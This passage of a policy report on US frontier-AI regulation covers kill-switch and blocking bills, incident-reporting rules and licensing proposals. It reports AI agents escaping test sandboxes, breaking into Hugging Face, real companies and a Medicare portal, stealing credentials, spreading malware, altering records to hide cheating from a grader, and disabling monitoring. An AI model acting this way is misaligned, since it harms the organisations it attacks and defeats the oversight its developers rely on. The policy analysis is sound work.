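where p is the chance that leaving the model available that day causes a catastrophe, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of a day's suspension. If a suspension cost $50 million a day and the catastrophe would do $30 billion of damage, the block would be justified whenever p was above 1 in 600. Nobody could have estimated p that precisely on the evening of 12 June. A few days of testing would have narrowed the range, so thin evidence might justify a short hold but should not justify a long one. American courts already work this way with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can grant before hearing the other side but which normally expire within 14 days.

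### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two proposals would replace the improvised power with a statutory one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. At about the same time, Anthropic held that government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, and by October it was circulating a bill to do that.

| | Order of 12 June | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
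|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Ground for acting | A national security concern, which the letter did not specify | A system that can cause catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of listed harms |
| Measure | Licence for access by foreign nationals | Anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown | Suspension of the model |

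*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to a break-in by OpenAI's models and to the Fable episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve records for investigators.

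Anthropic took Fable offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, so a duty to maintain a switch would have changed little in June. The graduated measures might have helped more, because officials could have started with something milder than a worldwide shutdown. But much would depend on how officials interpreted "can cause catastrophic harm". If they considered only capability, Mythos 5 might qualify however good its safeguards were.

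Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill. In June he had told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, but that the Fable order did not follow a clear, rules-based process free of favouritism. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues against a kill switch. A switch can create its own risks, since an attacker who gained control of it could cut off hospitals or banks that depend on a model.

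### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds also appear in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

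On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost the Fable case under this standard. It would have had to show that the jailbreak was about to cause a billion-dollar cyberattack, even though eight other models could match its reported results. That is a point in the draft's favour for people who think the June order was a mistake. But the word "imminent" could also protect a model that ought to be blocked. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, yet a judge might well find that the attack was neither likely nor imminent.

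In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Commerce needed only a letter in June, but under the draft it would have to make a detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, which would rule out the emergency power that California's officials later proposed.

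Under California's proposal, the shutdown would come before the court hearing, while Anthropic's draft would leave the model running until a judge ruled. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but only if officials can assemble convincing evidence that quickly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the draft shows that Anthropic is more afraid of rules being enforced against itself than worried about whether government can enforce rules against everyone. The June order had given Anthropic reason for that fear. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in the House. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the draft's language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

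## The Hugging Face breach and the reporting of AI incidents

A month after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline because of what attackers might do with it, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No attacker was involved. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release, and the research model did most of the damage.

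### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in shared software. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

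OpenAI had warnings well before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have found a way onto the internet; an OpenAI team notices some of this activity at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym but decide that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of the shared software, and take it offline |
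| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start getting onto the internet again, through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own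 internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement before anyone suspected OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and some matched credentials that Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken.

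### Harm before release

An inspector who examined models just before public release would not have seen the main model in this case. Inspecting GPT-5.6 Sol might not have helped much either, because the inspector would probably have examined it with its safeguards on. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. A model could therefore pass a check at release and still be dangerous in the developer's own laboratory.

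A release check cannot prevent harm that occurs during testing, though it is still useful because a public model is available to millions of people, some of whom want to misuse it. Requiring more tests would not be enough either. Testing a dangerous capability usually means turning safeguards off, so more tests could add to the danger if the law did not also set rules for containing them. To prevent this breach, a regulator would have needed standards for the sandbox, or a rule requiring OpenAI to stop the run when the alert came on 27 June.

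### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the breach, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The warnings in May and June are useful evidence for him.

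IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state contends that this testing exposes companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users to more danger than its benefits to society can justify. OpenAI could answer that the break-in hurt one company and that most of the wider harm is still hypothetical.

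The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but an order to change how the company tests its models, or to give up profits, would probably affect it far more. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

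### Anthropic's four incidents and the Medicare breach

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own test records on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, while gathering records for METR. In all four cases, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. It was told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment had been left online.

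Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's leaked credentials to get into its database. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the episode, it usually continued. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

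In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, partly because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

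In Australia, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not doing a hacking exercise, when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, on 19 June. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "found a way around" the blocks it encountered. The portal held aggregated figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

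Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox that takes security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

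| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| From break-in to discovery by the developer | 9 days | Up to about 3 months for three; about 7 months for the fourth | Up to 54 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | Same day | 3 days for the first three | At least 29 days |
| Main cause | Agents defeated the sandbox while trying to cheat | Test environment left open to the internet | Agent went round a website's blocks to get data |
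| Damage | Control of servers, stolen credentials and code | Stolen data and credentials, malware on 15 systems | Non-public files and statistics |

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of these, but OpenAI discovered its role fastest, in part because the victim noticed the attack and said so. Neither the Australian government nor the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed their breaches. In those cases, almost all the useful evidence was in the developers' own records. Better monitoring might have helped the developers discover the breaches sooner. The 29 days that followed discovery in the Medicare case are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach.

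### What developers must report

What a regulator learns from incident reports depends on the legal definition of an incident, the deadline and who receives the report.

California's SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarise them:

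- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury (the Forum's summary adds major property damage)
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit that behaviour

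A developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to CounselStack's text of the statute. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious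 harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

As of July, the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, had the broadest definition of a critical safety incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office includes "loss of control" without requiring that anyone be hurt. Reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce, but the summary gives no deadline for submitting them.

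Assuming that the models were large enough to be covered, the three sets of rules would have treated the break-ins differently.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's four | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable | No | No |
| EU code | Probably | Probably, at least for the worst | Arguable |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes | Arguable | Probably |

None of these incidents killed or injured anyone, or caused damage near SB 53's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining criterion is whether a model deceived its developer. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, but found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Lawyers could argue over whether this was deception of the developer, and whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Claude concealed nothing, and the Medicare agent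 evaded the government's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. A later case fits SB 53 better. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Under the EU code, a serious cyberattack is reportable even if nobody is hurt. But the Act covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that its research model was exempt. It would have a harder time arguing this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

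The FRONTIER Act's wording would cover many more events, perhaps including most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. It would also leave developers to judge what "loss of control" means. In July, for example, Anthropic might have said that its models had only followed instructions in a badly configured test, but by September its own assessment would have made that difficult to defend.

If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have missed both fixed deadlines. Counting from 12 August, the EU code's five-day deadline fell on 17 August and California's fifteen-day deadline on 27 August. Even a report made on time would have gone to EU or Californian authorities, and neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told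 Australia's parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a legal duty. The Australian government plans to introduce such a duty in a bill next year.

### Learning from near misses

Aviation shows why it can be worth reporting failures that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such errors and removed the names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

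AI developers have already learned from one another's disclosures. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Developers can also use the incidents to build better tests. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

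The warnings at OpenAI in May and June were near misses too, but SB 53 would probably not have required a report on them. If it had, a report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. A report on what staff saw in late May would have been due about a month before the break-in. But officials would still have had to recognise the report's importance, and even OpenAI's own incident managers did not see the significance of the agents' message board in early July.

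Companies have stronger reasons than pilots to keep quiet. NASA cannot punish the people who report to it, whereas Bonta argued against OpenAI in court using the number of incidents it had reported to his office. Other developers may conclude that they should search their records less thoroughly. Australia may offer an incentive to report. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. A company could use this protection after knowingly continuing unsafe tests, so it would make sense to limit it to unintentional failures, as aviation does.

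A legal deadline does not guarantee prompt reports. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took at least 50 days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of its 165 reportable data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

Under-reporting makes the number of incidents hard to interpret. If reports double, agents may be misbehaving more often, or developers may be checking more thoroughly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of past runs, and a company that never ran such a review would have had fewer incidents on record.

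Even a complete count could not tell a regulator how likely a first catastrophe is. Suppose that each of 80 incidents had the same independent chance, r, of becoming a catastrophe, and that none did. By the rule of three, r could still be as high as about 3/80, or nearly 4 per cent. The expected number of catastrophes in the next 80 incidents could then be as high as

80 × 3/80 = 3.

The number of incidents cancels out, so the result would be the same for 8,000 harmless incidents followed by 8,000 more. The true risk is probably much lower, judging by what the agents did rather than how often they did it. For example, they focused narrowly on finding test answers. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, but a more capable model may do more damage when it escapes.

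## Licensing: the 2023 proposals and the MONITOR Act

Under a licensing system, a developer must persuade a regulator before it can put a model on the market, whereas an incident report reaches the regulator after something has gone wrong. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and senators from both parties supported licensing. The idea then lost favour in Washington, but Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived it in December 2026.

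### From "An FDA for Algorithms" to the Senate

Most of these proposals borrow from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that courts would struggle with harm from complex algorithms, because it would be hard to work out what had gone wrong and who was responsible. He wanted sellers to need a federal agency's approval before they could sell the most dangerous algorithms. The seller would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that satisfactory measures would prevent harmful misuse.

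Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. He also called for independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published their own framework that September. According to a summary from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions mostly concern the company's conduct, so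 a company could run all four programmes and still build a dangerous model.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues worked out the idea more carefully in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They considered licences for deploying a frontier model and for developing one. A licence would depend on meeting safety standards. These would require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, choose safeguards based on the results and keep monitoring it after release.

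But they warned that licensing might overburden the developers of 2023. They thought it would be justified only if models posed severe enough risks to public safety and lighter rules looked inadequate. They also recommended agreed safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments knew what companies were building, and an authority with the expertise and power to enforce the rules, all of which a licensing system would need.

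### How drug regulators get their evidence

The FDA can refuse a drug with some confidence because companies must produce a lot of evidence. A company must apply before it tests a new drug on people, and wait 30 days in case the FDA objects. Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 100 people and look for side effects and a safe dose. Phase 2 trials involve up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials between 300 and 3,000. By the FDA's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass the third, so only 6 or 7 per cent pass all three.

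Testing a drug in stages limits the damage it can do, because a drug given to 50 volunteers can poison at most 50 people. AI developers can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but having few users does not limit the harm an agent can do. OpenAI's research model had no customers when it broke into Hugging Face. Rules that closely followed drug regulation would therefore require permission before dangerous tests as well as before release, and the regulator would inspect the sandbox much as the FDA inspects a trial's protocol.

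Drug approval also depends on a defined use. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, weighing its benefits against its side effects in patients with that condition. A general-purpose model has no such use, since people can ask the same model about a recipe or a pathogen. (Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since American doctors may prescribe them for unapproved uses, but a doctor still has to agree.) A regulator could instead approve a model together with its filters and access limits, which restrict what people can do with it. This would satisfy Tutt's condition about misuse, but only while the developer keeps the model on computers it controls.

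A third element, the comparison group, transfers better. Uplift trials already have one, just as drug trials have patients who take a placebo. But uplift trials are slow, and developers had more powerful models by the time Active Site published its results. A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, and its maker usually has a patent that will protect years of sales, whereas an AI developer may lose its lead while it waits.

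Drug trials and AI tests also differ in what they measure. A large drug trial can count heart attacks or deaths directly. Since 1992 the FDA has sometimes accepted a surrogate measure instead, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirms that patients benefit. Tests of whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe rely almost entirely on surrogates, and no later trial confirms the results.

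The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, nevertheless drew favourable lessons from the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023). It recommended requiring developers to show that their models are safe, giving regulators direct access to safety evidence, and charging developers fees to fund oversight throughout a model's life. These recommendations are useful even if AI evidence never becomes as good as drug evidence, because they concern who must produce the evidence and who gets to see it.

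Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They pointed out that regulators would find it hard to define the product, that nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to assign them probabilities, and that many companies may share the work of building and deploying a system. They thought better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could help with some of these problems.

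### The objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, opposed licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that because criminals will not apply for a licence and training keeps getting cheaper, a government could stop dangerous models from spreading only by policing computing very intrusively.

If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million and the computing needed to match the resulting model keeps halving every eight months, matching it will cost about $18 million in two years and $2 million in four, even if chips get no cheaper. Licensing the largest developers could therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. The delay could be valuable if people used it to patch software or stockpile vaccines.

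Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that licensing would concentrate the industry. Suppose an application cost $20 million in testing and legal fees. That would add about 14 per cent to the cost of a 10^26 run, which might deter a new competitor but would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue. Supporters of licensing can answer that training costs had already concentrated frontier development, and that a regulator could scale its fees to revenue. Companies would still have to wait for a licence, though, which is also harder on a company with one product.

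Companies may capture the regulator, and a government may use licences against companies it dislikes, much as Chinese officials can hold back a chatbot for political reasons. Published standards, written reasons for refusals and a right to go to court would make such abuse harder, though none of them would help much if the standards were vague.

The lack of an agreed test is the hardest of these objections to answer. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Neel Guha and colleagues, 2023) warned that licensing and other popular proposals might be technically or institutionally infeasible and might not achieve their supporters' goals.

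US drug regulators gained the power to refuse new drugs before the best tests existed, and that power gave companies a reason to pay for those tests. Congress began requiring evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The trial usually regarded as the first modern randomised one was published in 1948, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. This precedent applies only partly to AI, because an animal test could have shown in the 1930s that the solvent was poisonous, while nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research.

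Defenders of open models had a separate objection. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared models to general-purpose computers and argued that no developer can guarantee that other people will use them safely. A licence that required safety would therefore, he thought, forbid publishing the weights in practice and concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

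Howard was right that a developer cannot rely on filters that anyone can remove. But supporters of licensing draw the opposite conclusion, that models should be checked before release because nobody can recall them afterward. The case for licensing depends partly on what people can already download. Refusing to license a model no more capable than existing open ones would achieve little, but it would be reasonable to stop the release of the first open model that could guide a novice through making a virus.

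### Licensing returns to Congress

After 2023, international meetings shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption, as CSIS describes, and policymakers in Washington worried more about overregulation. A few members of Congress kept working on federal oversight. In December 2024, Republican Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models (U.S. Senate, 2024).

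Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would use the results to design a permanent system, which could include licensing and, for the most extreme capabilities, nationalisation. Testing first partly answers Guha and colleagues, since the government would learn what tests can show before deciding what models must pass. But in the meantime a developer could take part, get alarming results and release the model anyway.

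Anthropic called for much milder regulation in 2025 than it does today. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, was then urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk. By 30 November 2026, he was proposing independent tests and government authority to block models that seemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

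The American AI Security Act, from September 2026, proposed a 30-day review by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is an obvious choice to judge a model's hacking ability, but a less obvious one for biology or misalignment. Thirty days is enough for most automated tests but too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would license companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, and all charters would have to be renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would also need approval before release.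 The framework goes far beyond safety, for example by barring companies from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure and by requiring a union representative on their boards. It does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses it would cover.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in what his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, called a major AI safety package. He had argued for it since the autumn. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation should require them at every company. In October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argued that voluntary promises would fail because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind.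 A licence addresses this problem among American developers, since none can gain by skipping a review that all of them must pass, but it does less about foreign competitors.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models, requiring developers to get approval before releasing one. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, independent verification organisations would carry them out, and stronger state laws would remain in force. Hashim and colleagues see the Act as formalising the Trump administration's unpublished voluntary reviews. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent regulator. Putting it in Commerce would give companies less protection from political favouritism, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary.

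Licensing is stricter than a power to block models, even if both rely on the same tests. Suppose a regulator reviews 20 models, and the evidence shows that 2 are dangerous and 12 are safe but does not settle the other 6. With a blocking power, the government has to prove danger and can stop only 2 models, whereas licensing requires developers to prove safety and so stops 8. Because unsettled cases are common at present, as Anthropic found with its biology tests, the standard of proof matters a great deal. A regulator that required only reasonable grounds to believe a model was safe might approve most of the 6, while one that required near certainty might also refuse some of the 12.

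The alternative has support in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some unsafe models, though a company could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws.

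A right to go to court helps companies less under licensing. A company that challenges a block might persuade a judge to suspend the block during the case, but a company refused a licence normally cannot sell its model until it wins. If the case takes nine months, the model may be obsolete by then. Fast appeals would help, though judges would need technical advice to decide them well.

A licensing law also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator doesn't finish a review in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal check on releases would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each review occupies one team for six weeks. The regulator would need four teams to keep up. With two, it could complete about 17 reviews a year, leaving 13 models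 unreviewed. If a missed deadline counted as approval, developers could release those 13 without review, and if it counted as refusal, a staff shortage would keep them off the market even if they were safe.

Private testers could add capacity, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that somebody would have to build that industry from scratch. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent.

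### What has changed since 2023

Several of the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues wanted are now at least partly in place.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models dangerous enough to justify licensing | Stronger case: agents have broken into real organisations, and Anthropic treats its leading models as able to help with known biological weapons |
| Governments that know what companies are building | Partly met: the EU and three US states require disclosure, but federal testing agreements are voluntary |
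| An authority with expertise and power | Partly met: CAISI tests models but cannot refuse them; the EU's AI Office can restrict models but has few evaluators |
| Agreed safety standards | Mostly missing: the EU's code describes a process, but neither it nor US law sets a pass mark for dangerous capabilities |

Disclosure has advanced furthest, but a decision to approve or refuse a model depends most on safety standards, which have advanced least.

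A regulator could start with licence conditions it already knows how to check. It could refuse a licence to a company that had not secured its model weights, could not shut its model down or ran dangerous tests in a poorly isolated sandbox. An inspector can check all of these without knowing whether the model is misaligned. Such a licence would not certify that a model was safe, and its supporters would have to avoid claiming that it did. It might still have prevented some of the harm in 2026 if it had covered testing and internal use as well as release.

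### Prospects in the Congress of January 2027

The MONITOR Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Schiff will have to reintroduce it, though he will have more allies in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to their 173. They also cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

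These majorities are not large enough to enact a bill that President Trump opposes. Even if every Democrat supported it, the bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin thinks there are not quite enough votes yet to override a veto.

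Trump still prefers voluntary commitments, and his administration can point to some progress. On 3 December, the companies that signed its AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Republicans who dislike licensing can argue that Congress should wait to see whether these commitments work.

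Democrats also disagree about what to pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Ted Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and would reject any bill that stopped states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their committees, Lau and colleagues report. Committee rivalries have practical consequences. None of the 11 bills that the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

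Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, is more hopeful. She told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", because the public is more engaged and states are passing their own laws. A deal seems more likely to include audits and a power to block models than a licence for every release, since Thune and Cruz have already negotiated over a blocking power and the MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor. Unless Trump changes his mind or many more Republicans break with him, compulsory federal licensing will probably have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029.

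## The FRONTIER Act and independent auditors

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026. The bill would combine audits with a power to block models. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. Developers would not have to wait for approval, and the government would restrict a model only in an emergency.

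### Regulatory markets

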